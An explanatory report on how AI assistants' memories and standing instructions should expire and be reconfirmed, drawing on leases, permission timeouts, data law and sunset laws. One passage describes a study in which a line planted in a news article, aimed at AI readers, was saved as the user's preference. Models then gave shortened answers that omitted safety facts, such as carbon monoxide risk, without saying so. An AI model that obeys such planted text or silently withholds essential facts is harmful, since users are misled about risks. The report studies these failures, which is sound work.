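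An assistant can also turn a single request into a general preference. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on a case where the user asked for a two-line summary of a news article. In 45% of cases, one of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, then saved a general note that the user liked brief answers, although the request concerned only that article.

Cahyono's main experiment measured what such a note does later. It used 100 everyday questions with two or three facts that the user needs to know for safety or to make a sound decision. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to memory made every model leave out essential facts more often:

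| Model | Answers missing an essential fact, without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. A user who likes short answers has probably not agreed to an AI omitting information without saying so, and a short answer does not require it. When a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini said in 23 words that the generator should stand at least 20 feet from the house.

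The source of the preference matters too. In one version of the news article, Cahyono added a visible line telling AI assistants that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's own preference every time. Gemini's advice about the generator shrank to "Under an eave or awning", with no mention of carbon monoxide. Claude Haiku never saved the line, so the error is avoidable.

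The best remedy Cahyono tested was to have the model list the essential points without seeing the user's profile, then write a short answer that had to include them. In a harder version of the test, this cut DeepSeek's incomplete answers from 47% to 19%. A simple instruction not to omit important information cut them only to 31%, although the model then usually stated that it had left something out.

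It is less clear how much harm these omissions do. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, about a fifth of its plans were harmful or uninformed, with or without a preference in memory. Luna could fill the gaps from its own knowledge, but many people could not. The questions also came from an AI model, with one human reviewer and no experts in the relevant fields.

### Memories applied outside their domain

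A preference with no recorded scope can also affect answers about unrelated subjects. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 combinations of stored memories and a question. In 200 of these, the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life and should not have affected the answer. The median model failed on 53% of these 200, and failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. The worst results came when memories about education affected answers about health.

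The researchers used another 200 combinations to test whether a stored belief or trait made the model agree with the user when it should have been objective. The median failure rate was 97.8%. Both figures exaggerate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations that caused failures and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. The models tested are also older than the best current ones. But memory clearly contributed, because failures in the cross-domain test fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when the researchers swapped in memories from other combinations.

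The remaining 100 combinations required a memory for a good answer and were included to catch models that did well by ignoring memory. GPT-4o failed only 13% of the cross-domain cases but 53% of these. When the software passed on only memories whose meaning was very close to the question, cross-domain failures fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use a needed memory rose from 20% to 97%. Similarity of meaning is a poor substitute for scope because an assistant planning a birthday party needs to remember a nut allergy, even though the two have little in common.

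## Choosing between an end date and an end event

An assistant that has recorded Bridget's reasons for her instructions can use them to decide how each one should end. *Time-based expiry* ends an instruction after a set period or on a set date. *Event-triggered expiry* ends it when a specified event happens, such as her son leaving nursery. An instruction can also have both, as in "until he leaves nursery, but for no more than 12 months".

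An end date works even if nobody notices the event, but it also ends many rules that still hold. At the rates for moving house given earlier, 87% to 91% of people still live at the same address after a year, so an assistant that dropped "deliver to my home" after 12 months would be wrong about nine times in ten. When a rule reaches its end date, the assistant should therefore usually ask whether it still applies instead of deleting it.

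An end event avoids that mistake, but the instruction stays in force if the assistant never learns that the event has happened. If Bridget doesn't mention that her son has started school, the record looks the same as it would if he were still at nursery.

If a rule has both an end date and an end event, the date limits how long the rule can stay in force after an event the assistant misses. Suppose Bridget's rule runs for 12 months at a time and the event is equally likely to fall at any point in that term. If the assistant never notices such events, the rule stays in force for an average of six months too long. If it notices three in four of them straight away, the average falls to six weeks. Without the end date, a missed event would leave the rule running indefinitely.

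### Leases

Computer scientists worked out a version of this combination for shared files. A workstation that keeps its own copy of a file saves time, but the copy goes stale when somebody changes the original on the server. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed giving each copy a short term:

1. The workstation fetches the file and receives a lease on it for, say, 10 seconds.
2. During those 10 seconds, it uses its copy without checking.
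3. After that, it must check with the server before using the copy again. The server extends the lease and sends a new version if the file has changed.
4. If somebody wants to change the file during the lease, the server first asks the workstation for approval. The workstation gives it and discards its copy.
5. If the workstation doesn't reply, perhaps because it has crashed, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change.

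Step 4 is an end event, and step 5 is the end date that backs it up if the event is missed. A lease of zero seconds would mean checking before every use, while an infinite lease would rely entirely on messages getting through. The Andrew file system switched from checking before every use to relying on messages, and Gray and Cheriton point out that it could then no longer guarantee correct copies after a communication failure.

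They also calculated how much a lease reduces checking. If a workstation reads a file R times a second and the lease lasts t seconds, it checks 1/(1 + Rt) times as often as it would with no lease. They measured R at 0.864, so a 10-second lease cuts the checks to about 10% and a 30-second lease to about 4%. Most of the reduction comes from the first few seconds. Total server traffic with a 10-second lease was only 4.5% higher than with an infinite one.

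A server can delay a change to a file until every copy has gone, but Bridget's son will start school whether or not her rule has lapsed. An end date therefore can't prevent the rule from going out of date and can only limit how long it stays in force afterward. Checking with Bridget is also far more of a burden than checking with a server, which affects how long the interval should be.

### Caches, tokens and certificates

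Saved copies of web pages usually expire by time alone. A site can give a page a lifetime of an hour, and the browser may reuse its copy for that long. The browser then checks whether the page has changed, and if it hasn't, the server can confirm that instead of sending it again. The server isn't required to report changes during the hour, so a shopper may see an old price until the hour ends.

Sign-in systems use both end dates and end events. When someone signs in to a work account, the system issues tokens, which are digital passes that other services accept. In Microsoft's system, ID tokens last an hour by default, and the refresh tokens used to obtain new ones expire after 90 days without use. According to Microsoft's guidance on session lifetimes, some events end a session early, including a password change or the disabling of an account. A later end date is safe when the service is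 reliably notified of such events. Microsoft allows tokens to last up to 28 hours where an app and a service support continuous access evaluation, which notifies the service almost immediately.

Website certificates have moved the other way, toward shorter fixed lifetimes. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right site. The issuer can revoke one early, for example after a thief copies the site's secret key, but browsers do not always check for revocations. Partly for that reason, the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules, voted in 2025 to cut the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The limit has been 200 days since March 2026. By the same reasoning, if an assistant can read the nursery's emails, Bridget's rule can safely run longer between checks than if the assistant has to wait for her to mention the change.

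### How permissions and consent expire

Phones, browsers and banks already put time limits on permissions that people would otherwise forget:

| Permission or consent | Period | What restarts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Android app permissions | "A few months" | Use of the app |
| Chrome permissions such as camera and location | 60 days | A visit to the site |
| Cookie choices in France | 6 months (recommended) | A new choice |
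| Bank data in the EU | 180 days | Proving one's identity to the bank again |
| Bank data in the UK | 90 days | Reconfirming consent with the app |
| Bank data in Australia | Up to 12 months for individuals | A new consent |

Google (2021) explained that people with dozens of apps find it hard to keep track of the permissions they have granted. Android therefore resets an app's permissions after a few months without use. The Register (2021) asked whether Google had left the period vague to stop developers from gaming it, and a spokesperson confirmed that it had. The phone notifies the user of the reset, but according to Google's *App hibernation*, reopening the app does not restore the permissions, and the user must grant them again.

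According to source code published by Chromium (2025), the project behind the browser, Chrome revokes a site's permissions 60 days after the user's last visit. If the user restores them from Chrome's list of revoked permissions, the site becomes exempt from later automatic removal. This treats the second approval as strong evidence that the user wants the permissions, which seems right, but it also makes them permanent, and the user may not want them in five years. Android Authority reported that Chrome also offers one-time permissions for a camera or microphone, which avoid this problem because they never become standing permissions.

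Chrome now uses both kinds of trigger to revoke notification permissions. Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* reported that users interact with fewer than 1% of notifications. *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* (Buonomo, Li and Davawala, 2026) describes how Chrome removes the permission from sites the user has not engaged with recently and from sites that have repeatedly triggered warnings about suspicious messages.

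Clocks that restart with use would work badly for standing instructions if the assistant's own actions counted as use. Android has a mild form of this problem, since Google counts some activity by other apps as use even when the user does nothing. Bridget's assistant buys groceries every week, so her $60 permission would never look unused, even if she no longer wanted it. Only something Bridget does herself, such as changing an order, should restart the clock. These clocks could also end an instruction too early, because an instruction about what to do in an emergency may go unused for years and still matter.

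Cookie rules also protect people from repeated questions. The French regulator CNIL considers it good practice to keep a consent or a refusal for six months, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2020). Osborne Clarke's *French data protection authority adopts final guidelines on cookies* adds that sites should judge the period case by case. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would bar sites across the EU from asking again for the same purpose for at least six months after a refusal, as Osborne Clarke explains. It was still a proposal when Euronews (2026) reported on it in May.

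The EU and UK both found it too burdensome to make customers repeat identity checks every 90 days to keep sharing their bank data. Budgeting apps read a customer's accounts with permission, and EU rules let banks skip repeated identity checks for up to 90 days. But this exemption was optional, and some banks demanded a check every time the app connected. A customer with accounts at three banks had to repeat the process at each one, and the apps lost customers who still wanted the service. In 2022 the European Commission made the exemption mandatory for these apps and extended it to 180 days, with effect from July 2023.

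The UK's Financial Conduct Authority kept the 90 days but made renewal easier. Since 2022, customers have reconfirmed their consent with the app instead of going back to each bank, and they can do so for several accounts at once. If a customer does not reconfirm, the app must stop collecting data. Australia chose a longer period from the start and now lets businesses give consent for up to seven years. The two reforms suggest that when users fail to renew something they still want, the designer can either lengthen the period or make renewal easier.

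When these permissions expire, the software goes back to asking or refusing. In these systems, a "no" never becomes a "yes" just because time has passed, and even when a cookie refusal expires, the site only asks again. These precedents don't support an assistant that lets "never share my address" expire and then starts sharing the address.

### What European data law adds

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives companies two duties that bear on old memories. The *accuracy* duty requires them to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for its purpose. The *storage limitation* duty forbids them from keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than its purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period, but under its introductory text, companies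 should set time limits for deletion or periodic review.

The first duty resembles an end event and the second an end date. Neither determines whether an instruction still applies. If Bridget's son starts school, "Bridget's son attends nursery" becomes inaccurate, but her late start at work may still justify the meeting rule. An expired instruction may also still be useful, for example to explain why the assistant declined a meeting last spring. A company can then keep the record for that purpose and prevent the assistant from acting on it, but it also needs to limit how long it keeps the record.

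### Decay by half-life

Some AI memory systems let each memory fade instead of giving it an end date. The usual formula gives a memory of age t the weight 2^(−t/h), where h is its half-life. This is the same curve as e^(−λt), with λ = ln(2)/h. With a half-life of six days, a 30-day-old memory has a weight of 2^(−5), or about 3% of its original weight.

*SF-AMS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that subtracts the same amount from every memory's score at each step and adds to the score when the system uses the memory. The rule is meant to keep the most useful entries in a store that holds 300. This suits a limited store, but a note about a nut allergy that never came up would lose points as fast as one about last week's lunch order.

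No single half-life can correctly weight both a chronic illness and a flight tomorrow. Suppose a user mentioned having diabetes a year ago, and on Monday mentions a flight on Tuesday. By Wednesday the flight is over, but the diabetes still matters. With a half-life of h days, the flight's weight is 2^(−2/h) and the weight for diabetes is 2^(−365/h), so the flight has the higher weight whatever h is.

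*Fortunate Recall* gives different kinds of fact different half-lives, from 19 days for identity and relationships to four days for logistics. This helps but doesn't solve the problem. On Wednesday, the fact about the flight still has 71% of its weight. Even with the 19-day half-life, the fact about diabetes has less than two millionths of its weight, so the system has to find it another way, such as by its similarity to the question.

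The half-lives can't simply match how long facts last. In an earlier version of the system, decay rates differed by a factor of 800, and facts about identity took up 64% of the top five places whatever the user asked. The designers reduced the factor to 5.3, although the real rates of change discussed earlier differ by a factor of about 80.

The flight needs a different mechanism. *Fortunate Recall* ties the weight of obligations and logistics to the time of the event, so that it rises as the event approaches and drops quickly afterwards. The paper proves that a score that only falls with age cannot produce this pattern.

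### Tests of memories that expire

In a test of 516 questions about 40 invented people, whose conversations covered 18 simulated months, *Fortunate Recall* retrieved suitable memories for 76.9% of the questions, compared with 61% for Mem0, an existing memory system. On questions about expired arrangements, it scored 88% and Mem0 65%. When a language model answered using only the retrieved memories, it made up answers to 13.0% of all the questions with *Fortunate Recall* and 32.2% with Mem0, but it also declined to answer more often with *Fortunate Recall*, in 42% of cases.

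A second experiment removed the categories and their separate half-lives, keeping only the rules for replacing old values, ending items at their event time and hiding what the user had taken back. The share of correct answers hardly changed, but made-up answers rose from 12.0% to 24.2%. The simple rules therefore seem to account for most of the gain in correct answers, while the categories helped the model avoid guessing.

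The results were less clear on BEAM, a test by another team. *Fortunate Recall* answered 131 of 280 questions correctly, compared with 92 for Mem0, but a version with all its expiry and replacement rules switched off answered 135. The replacement rule sometimes retired the current value by mistake. Language models graded all the answers, and no human checked the grades.

In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) describe a system that gives each memory its own lifespan. It stores memories in a small set of extra weights attached to a language model. A controller decides whether to store each fact, how strongly, and for how long. The researchers tested whether the model recalled each fact while it was valid and answered "Unknown" after it had expired.

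The researchers invented 909 users and tested the system on 15 of them, averaging accuracy over five kinds of fact. The full system scored 0.56. A version that always stored related facts in the right place scored 0.60, but its score fell to 0.48 when they replaced the separate lifespans with a single decay rate. With the single rate, it correctly answered "Unknown" for only 9% of expired short-lived facts.

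However, separate lifespans lowered accuracy on long-lasting facts to 0.39, from 0.57 under the single rate. Facts shared storage space, so a new short-lived fact could pass its early end date on to an old, stable one. When long-lasting facts had their own space, the system recalled 70% of them while they were valid, up from 33%. Designers of ordinary memory features could make the same mistake by attaching one end date to a summary that includes both a nut allergy and a holiday booking.

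Working out how long each fact would last was the harder problem. A conventional memory system that looked up stored text scored 0.53 with a large model, and 0.82 when the researchers gave it that information. Users could supply some of it when they give an instruction.

### Triggers for six everyday instructions

An end date alone suits a permission with no obvious end event, because the assistant can go back to asking the user once the permission runs out. With a six-month limit, Bridget's grocery permission could cost her at most $1,560 after she stopped wanting it. An end event alone is enough only when software can check for it reliably. Most other temporary arrangements need both. A safety restriction, such as one for an allergy, should have neither, because dropping it wrongly could cause serious harm and the user loses little if the assistant keeps it too long.

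| Instruction | Trigger | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| "Decline meetings before 10, because I take my son to nursery" | Event and date | When he leaves nursery; if there is no news by September 2027, the assistant asks |
| "Spend up to $60 a week on groceries without asking" | Date | After six months, unless Bridget renews it |
| "My flight is at 6 a.m. tomorrow" | Date, taken from the event | At departure; the date moves if the airline changes the time |
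| "Send parcels to my neighbour while the builders are here" | Event and date | When the builders finish; the assistant asks on the planned finish date, since they may overrun |
| "Run the project's tests with this command" | Event | When the project's own settings name a different command |
| "I'm allergic to nuts" | Neither | Only when the user reports a change |

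## Deciding how often to ask again

The six-month limit on Bridget's grocery permission is a guess. *Reconfirmation*, asking the user whether an instruction still holds, takes a little of Bridget's time, and her answer will usually be yes. But the longer the assistant waits to ask, the longer it may act on something she no longer wants. With rough estimates of the burden of asking and the harm of acting on an outdated instruction, the assistant can calculate how often to ask.

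### How much of the time an item is current

Search engines have the same problem with their copies of web pages. A page can change at any time, and the search engine finds out only when its crawler, the program that fetches pages, visits again. Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, assumed a constant risk of change, as in the earlier estimates of λ, and a crawler that returns at a fixed interval I. Averaging e^(−λt), the chance that a copy is still correct after a time t, over the interval gives the share of the time that the copy is current:

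(1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

If the crawler visits as often as the page changes on average, λI is 1 and the copy is current 63% of the time. The crawler sometimes finds nothing new and sometimes finds a page that changed soon after its previous visit. Keeping the copy current 80% of the time requires a λI below 0.46, or about two visits per change. For an instruction that changes once every two years on average (a λ of 0.5 a year), that means asking about every 11 months.

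Cho and Garcia-Molina checked their assumption by fetching about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the prediction. But four months was too short to test pages that rarely change, and most standing instructions are more like those pages.

### The best interval

Suppose each question costs the user c minutes, and a stale instruction costs h minutes for each year that the assistant keeps following it. Asking every I years costs c/I minutes a year. When λI is small, the instruction is stale for about λI/2 of the time, so staleness costs about hλI/2 minutes a year. A shorter interval raises the cost of asking and lowers the cost of staleness, and the total is lowest when the two are equal:

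c/I = hλI/2, so I = √(2c/(hλ))

With c = 1 minute, h = 30 minutes a year and λ = 0.5, the best interval is √(2/15) years, or about 133 days. Bridget would spend about 2.7 minutes a year answering and lose about as much time to staleness. Using the exact share instead of λI/2 gives 142 days, so the approximation is good enough.

If staleness does ten times as much harm, the interval falls to 42 days. Bridget then loses about 17 minutes a year in total. She would lose 30 minutes if the assistant kept to 133 days, and also 30 minutes if it asked ten times as often, every 13 days. The table applies the formula to some of the change rates estimated earlier, with one minute per question:

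| What might change | λ per year | Ask every (h = 30) | Ask every (h = 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions to an AI | 0.045 | 444 days | 140 days |
| Employer | 0.25 | 188 days | 60 days |
| Most-used search filter | about 1 | 94 days | 30 days |

The square root also makes errors in estimating λ matter less. An assistant that overestimates λ by a factor of four will ask twice as often as it should, but this raises the total loss by only 25%.

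Some things change too fast to be worth asking about. A fresh answer stays good for 1/λ years on average, so it can't save more than h/λ minutes on average. With h at 30, a one-minute question takes more time than it saves if the preference lasts less than about 12 days on average. Cho and Garcia-Molina reached a similar conclusion for a crawler that can make only five visits a day to five pages, which change one, two, three, four and five times a day. The schedule that keeps the most copies current leaves out the page that changes most often. This result assumes that every stale copy does equal harm, which isn't true of instructions. Still, if a user will tolerate only a few questions a year, the AI probably shouldn't use one to ask about this week's mood.

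### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes a constant risk of change, which doesn't suit Bridget's nursery rule. Asking once at the start of the school year would be better than asking in July and again in November. Changes also cluster. A new job may alter her hours and her commute in the same week, so once the assistant learns of one change, it should ask about the other early. Li, Cline and Loguinov (2015) worked out the penalty for staleness under other patterns of change in *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication*, but an assistant would need to know the pattern to use their results.

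It also assumes that the harm continues until the assistant asks. If Bridget stops wanting the groceries, she will see them arrive and can cancel the permission herself. That makes a six-month interval easier to defend than the possible loss of $3,120 a year suggests. She gets no such signal when her assistant declines a meeting.

Finally, the formula assumes that harm builds up evenly over time. An old instruction to send contracts to a lawyer whom Bridget has since dismissed does no harm until the assistant uses it, and then one email may do irreversible damage. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, notes that an irreversible action may justify checking much sooner. When an instruction could lead to such an action, asking before each use is safer than asking at any fixed interval.

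### Agents that reconsider often or rarely

Reconsidering can also take up the agent's time. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared "bold" agents, which rarely reconsider their plans, with "cautious" ones, which do so often. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent carries tiles to holes while objects appear and disappear at a speed the researcher chooses. Their experiments showed that sticking to a plan can benefit an agent even though the world keeps changing.

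In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the work in a more complex Tileworld, testing 14 levels of commitment and 11 speeds of change. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to consider every change it noticed. The most committed agent scored higher on average at every speed, although the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest speeds.

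The advantage of commitment first grew and then shrank as the world sped up. In a slow world, the agent usually had time to think, so stopping did little harm. In a very fast world, a committed agent missed more opportunities, which offset some of the benefit of the time it saved.

These results depend on how much time and computation reconsidering takes, which may be very little for a language model. In *PilotRL* (2025), an agent's success rate in a simulated world was 14.96% lower when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that an agent should replan at every disturbance if replanning takes no time or computation and changing the plan doesn't disrupt anyone else.

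Only questions take up Bridget's time, so her assistant can check her calendar far more often than it asks her anything. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests whether agents that operate phones observe this distinction. Its tasks leave out some details that are in the user's history and others that only the user knows, and a good agent asks only about the second kind.

### People stop reading the questions

The formula gives the hundredth question the same weight as the first, but people pay less attention to questions they see often. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which repeated security warnings produced less activity in the brain's visual processing centre. This habituation can spread between systems, so Bridget may already pay less attention to prompts when her assistant sends its first. Attention recovers after a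 break, and varying how a warning looks also helps.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

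Anthropic was arguing for an automated check to replace the prompts, and the testers had less at stake than on their own projects. Neither point explains why testers did worse in longer sessions. The low starting figure is also worrying, because it means most testers approved the dangerous command even before they had seen many prompts.

Reconfirmation questions would be much rarer than permission prompts, but they would still add up. An assistant that held 200 items and asked about each one every 133 days would ask about 550 questions a year. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to chatbot users, recommends giving priority to consequential concerns and limiting redundant warnings. An assistant following that advice would leave most stored preferences alone and ask about the few that could do real damage.

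The wording of the question probably matters too. The same Claude Code users who approve nearly every permission prompt reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because a plan gives them something to judge. Bridget would probably answer "I've declined 14 meetings before 10 since March. Should I keep doing that?" more carefully than "Is this rule still correct?"

The assistant could let users choose when it asks again, but they may use this option to put off the decision. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) studied software that tries to change people's habits and asks them how demanding it should be. Users most often chose to have no intervention on that visit and to be asked again on the next one. Among the 349 users who made at least ten choices, the preferred timing of the next question stayed mostly stable. Some of them may have wanted frequent questions, but the pattern also fits people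 who kept postponing the effort.

### Agents forget how users want to be asked

An assistant should also learn from its user's reactions to its questions. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can learn 14 preferences about how they should behave, such as when to ask before acting. They simulated four users based on characters from two television comedies, with separate preferences for work and personal life. Each user had 99 sessions over four simulated months, during which five of the user's preferences changed.

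Agents with no memory chose the right behaviour 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Agents using three memory systems that retrieve relevant items did no better, at about 50%. An agent that kept its notes in a text file and read the whole file each time reached 59.2%. When a preference changed, agents had to be right both before and after the change, and even the agent with the text file did this only 25.4% of the time.

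When the researchers told the agents the right setting directly, they chose it almost every time, so the main problem was getting that information from memory. In two cases the researchers examined closely, every retrieval system had stored the user's objection but failed to find it when it mattered. Agents using the text file often applied a work preference to personal life, or the reverse.

Four fictional users are a small sample, and a language model played them, so real users might be easier or harder to learn from. Still, an assistant shouldn't rely on a model's memory to know when it last asked Bridget about her meeting rule. Ordinary software can store the date she answered and the date to ask again.

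### How much survives by inertia

Research on subscriptions suggests that if Bridget has never cancelled an instruction to her assistant, that is only weak evidence that she still wants it. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used US payment card records to study ten services that renew automatically until the customer cancels. When a card expires or goes missing, customers usually have to enter the new card's details to keep a subscription, so they have to decide again whether they want it.

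The share of the original subscribers who remained fell by about 8 percentage points a month around card replacement, compared with 2 points in other months. Some customers could have moved the subscription to another card, but few seem to have switched cards altogether, because their spending on groceries and petrol recovered almost completely on the replacement card.

Einav and colleagues estimate that inattention raised the sellers' revenue by 87% on average, ranging from 14% to 230% depending on the service. Requiring an active choice every six months would remove about 45% of the extra revenue. These estimates hold prices and the initial group of subscribers fixed, but both might change if the law required regular renewal.

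Some of the drop at card replacement probably comes from people who still wanted the service but found entering card details a nuisance. The researchers also fitted a model in which customers are attentive but find it a hassle to act, and it explained the data nearly as well. They think inattention is probably more important but describe the evidence as circumstantial.

In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, Strulov-Shlain stresses that the remedy depends on why customers don't cancel. If they forgot, asking them helps, but if cancelling is tedious, the company should make it easier. Both problems could apply to Bridget's assistant, but forgetting is the greater risk with her meeting rule, since the rule doesn't appear on a bank statement as a subscription does.

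### When the user doesn't answer

Bridget may also ignore the question. The assistant can then continue to follow the instruction, suspend it until she answers, or end it:

| Default | If she still wants the instruction | If she no longer wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | She loses nothing | The harm continues |
| Suspend | She loses its benefit until she answers | The harm stops |
| End | She loses its benefit and has to give it again | The harm stops |

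If her silence is not evidence either way, the chance that she still wants the instruction is e^(−λt), where t is the time since her last answer. With a λ of 0.5 and a question every 133 days, the chance is 83% at the first unanswered question and 58% at the third. Suspending the instruction is better at the first question only if wrongly continuing would do more than five times as much harm as wrongly suspending, but by the third that ratio falls to about 1.4. The best default can therefore change the longer she doesn't answer.

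The assistant should suspend the grocery permission after the first unanswered question, because Bridget can approve the next order in a few seconds. It should continue to respect a nut allergy no matter how many questions she ignores. The meeting rule falls between these, so the assistant might keep following it after one unanswered question and suspend it after three. While the rule is suspended, the assistant can let Bridget decide on invitations to early meetings rather than accepting them itself.

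Suspending an instruction is usually better than ending it because the assistant can restore it as soon as Bridget replies. In the subscription data, about 20% of accounts that dropped a service for at least two months returned to it within the 25 months studied. Some of those customers had probably changed their minds twice, but a suspended instruction would help them just as much as someone who had missed the question. The assistant can end the instruction later if Bridget goes a long time without asking for it back.

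## What sunset laws and medical stop orders show about periodic renewal

Like Bridget's grocery permission, some laws and medical orders end on a set date unless somebody renews them. Legislatures and hospitals have long used such limits, and their history gives some idea of when having to renew makes people reconsider and when they simply sign.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson argued in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789) that no generation has the right to bind the next, so a law should expire once most of the adults alive when it passed have died. To work out how long that takes, he imagined a country where the same number of people are born every year and die at the ages recorded in a table by the French naturalist Buffon. He calculated that half of the people over 21 on any given day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later.

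Jefferson held that a law should lapse after about 19 years. He assumed that the number of adults stays constant, so by then people who came of age after the vote would outnumber the surviving voters. Enforcing a law for longer, he wrote, "is an act of force and not of right". Property law also limits how long the dead can control what they leave behind.

Jefferson's argument about generations doesn't fit Bridget, who gave her instructions herself and can still change them. But he also answered an objection that does apply to her, that people can always repeal a law they no longer want. He replied that repeal is much harder than it sounds, because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. Canceling a rule can be hard for Bridget for a different reason, which is that she first has to remember it exists.

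James Madison warned in his 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that if laws expired automatically, a country might fail to renew them in time and be left with none. Each deadline would also set people who wanted the old arrangement back against people who wanted a new one, and property would lose value as the date approached. Unlike Jefferson, Madison preferred to assume that people accept a law unless they object.

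### How a sunset review works in Texas

A *sunset clause* ends a law or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. Texas followed in 1977 and gave the reviews to a *sunset commission* of ten legislators and two members of the public. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?* describes the process:

1. State law sets an end date for each agency, typically 12 years after its last renewal.
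2. The agency submits a report on its own work, including its problems.
3. The commission's staff spend three to eight months examining the agency and publish their recommendations. They begin by asking whether Texas still needs it.
4. The commission holds a public hearing and votes about a month later.
5. The legislature considers a bill to continue the agency, usually with changes. If no bill passes, the agency has a year to close down.

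Texas law also specifies the questions for reviewers to ask. *Sunset in Texas* (Sunset Advisory Commission, 2023) lists them, including whether the agency could be less burdensome and still protect the public, whether it duplicates the work of others, and whether abolishing it would cause the state to lose federal money. The last question is useful because it makes reviewers consider what would happen after the agency ended.

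Texas has carried out 603 sunset reviews since 1977, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. It abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7% of reviews) and another 54 while moving or merging their functions (9%). The other reviews left the agency in place but often altered it. Since 2001, the legislature has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations for new law. The commission also says it has saved $17 for every dollar it receives, but this figure deserves some caution because the commission benefits from a high estimate.

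One of the commission's successes also shows how much a review can miss. In 2018–19 it found that Texas was regulating alcohol under laws that had barely changed since 1935, and the state then cut the number of licence and permit types from 75 to 36. Texas had by then been running sunset reviews on a 12-year cycle for four decades, so those rules had presumably survived earlier reviews.

### What happened in other states

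By 1982, 36 states had some form of sunset law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) describes a 2001 survey of states. Of the 45 that replied, 32 had adopted a sunset process, and half of those had later dropped it. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they brought in. Alabama's legislature took on so many reviews at once that it could not do them seriously.

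States terminated 271 boards and agencies in the first six years after Colorado's law, but only 54 more by January 1989. The first reviews may have removed the easy cases, or later reviews may have become routine. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* points out that most of the agencies that ended were minor.

The reviews may have worked even though they ended few agencies, since most agencies may have been worth keeping. In a Common Cause survey quoted in an Alaska Legislature document, two-thirds of respondents in sunset states named greater efficiency and accountability as main benefits. But Common Cause had campaigned for these laws, and the survey measured opinions. At least one-sixth of the states doing reviews could document savings.

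A 2025 study by Jones and Quandt is a stronger test. It used state data from 1963 to 2022 to compare changes in states that adopted sunset laws with changes in states that did not. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, it separated sunsets on agencies from sunsets on individual rules and sunsets run by the executive. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that agency sunsets had the most consistent gains, although the gains varied a good deal between states. Sunsets on rules helped only where legislators examined the rules properly and a rule ended if they did nothing. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, which advocates changes in state policy, so independent replication would be valuable.

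### Whether a deadline produces a review

The case for sunsets rests partly on the idea that legislators know more by the renewal date, when they can see how the law has worked. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) argues that temporary laws should be the normal choice in some areas, notably when legislators respond to a newly recognised risk that they know little about. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) counters that sunsets don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. They can both be right about different laws. A deadline gives lawmakers an occasion to use new evidence, but it doesn't ensure that anyone collects it.

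Sunsets also shift the burden of acting. Blocking a bill is normally easier than passing one, which protects existing agencies. When an agency has an end date, its supporters need the votes to renew it, and its critics can raise problems that would otherwise stay in committee.

However, everyone who wants something from the legislature knows the renewal has to pass. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, complains that special interests have used sunset bills to expand government. Sometimes the bill fails even though nobody wants the agency to close. According to the Texas Comptroller, legislators did not pass the bill for the state's transportation department in 2009 and needed a special session to keep it running.

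*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* gives a less obvious reason to distrust renewals. It argues that renewal depends on what the law would be without the temporary measure, and on whether key legislators would accept that. They may renew a poor law because they dislike the alternative more. Similarly, if Bridget finds it tedious to approve every order, she may renew her $60 limit even though she would prefer $40.

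### The lapse of Section 702 in 2026

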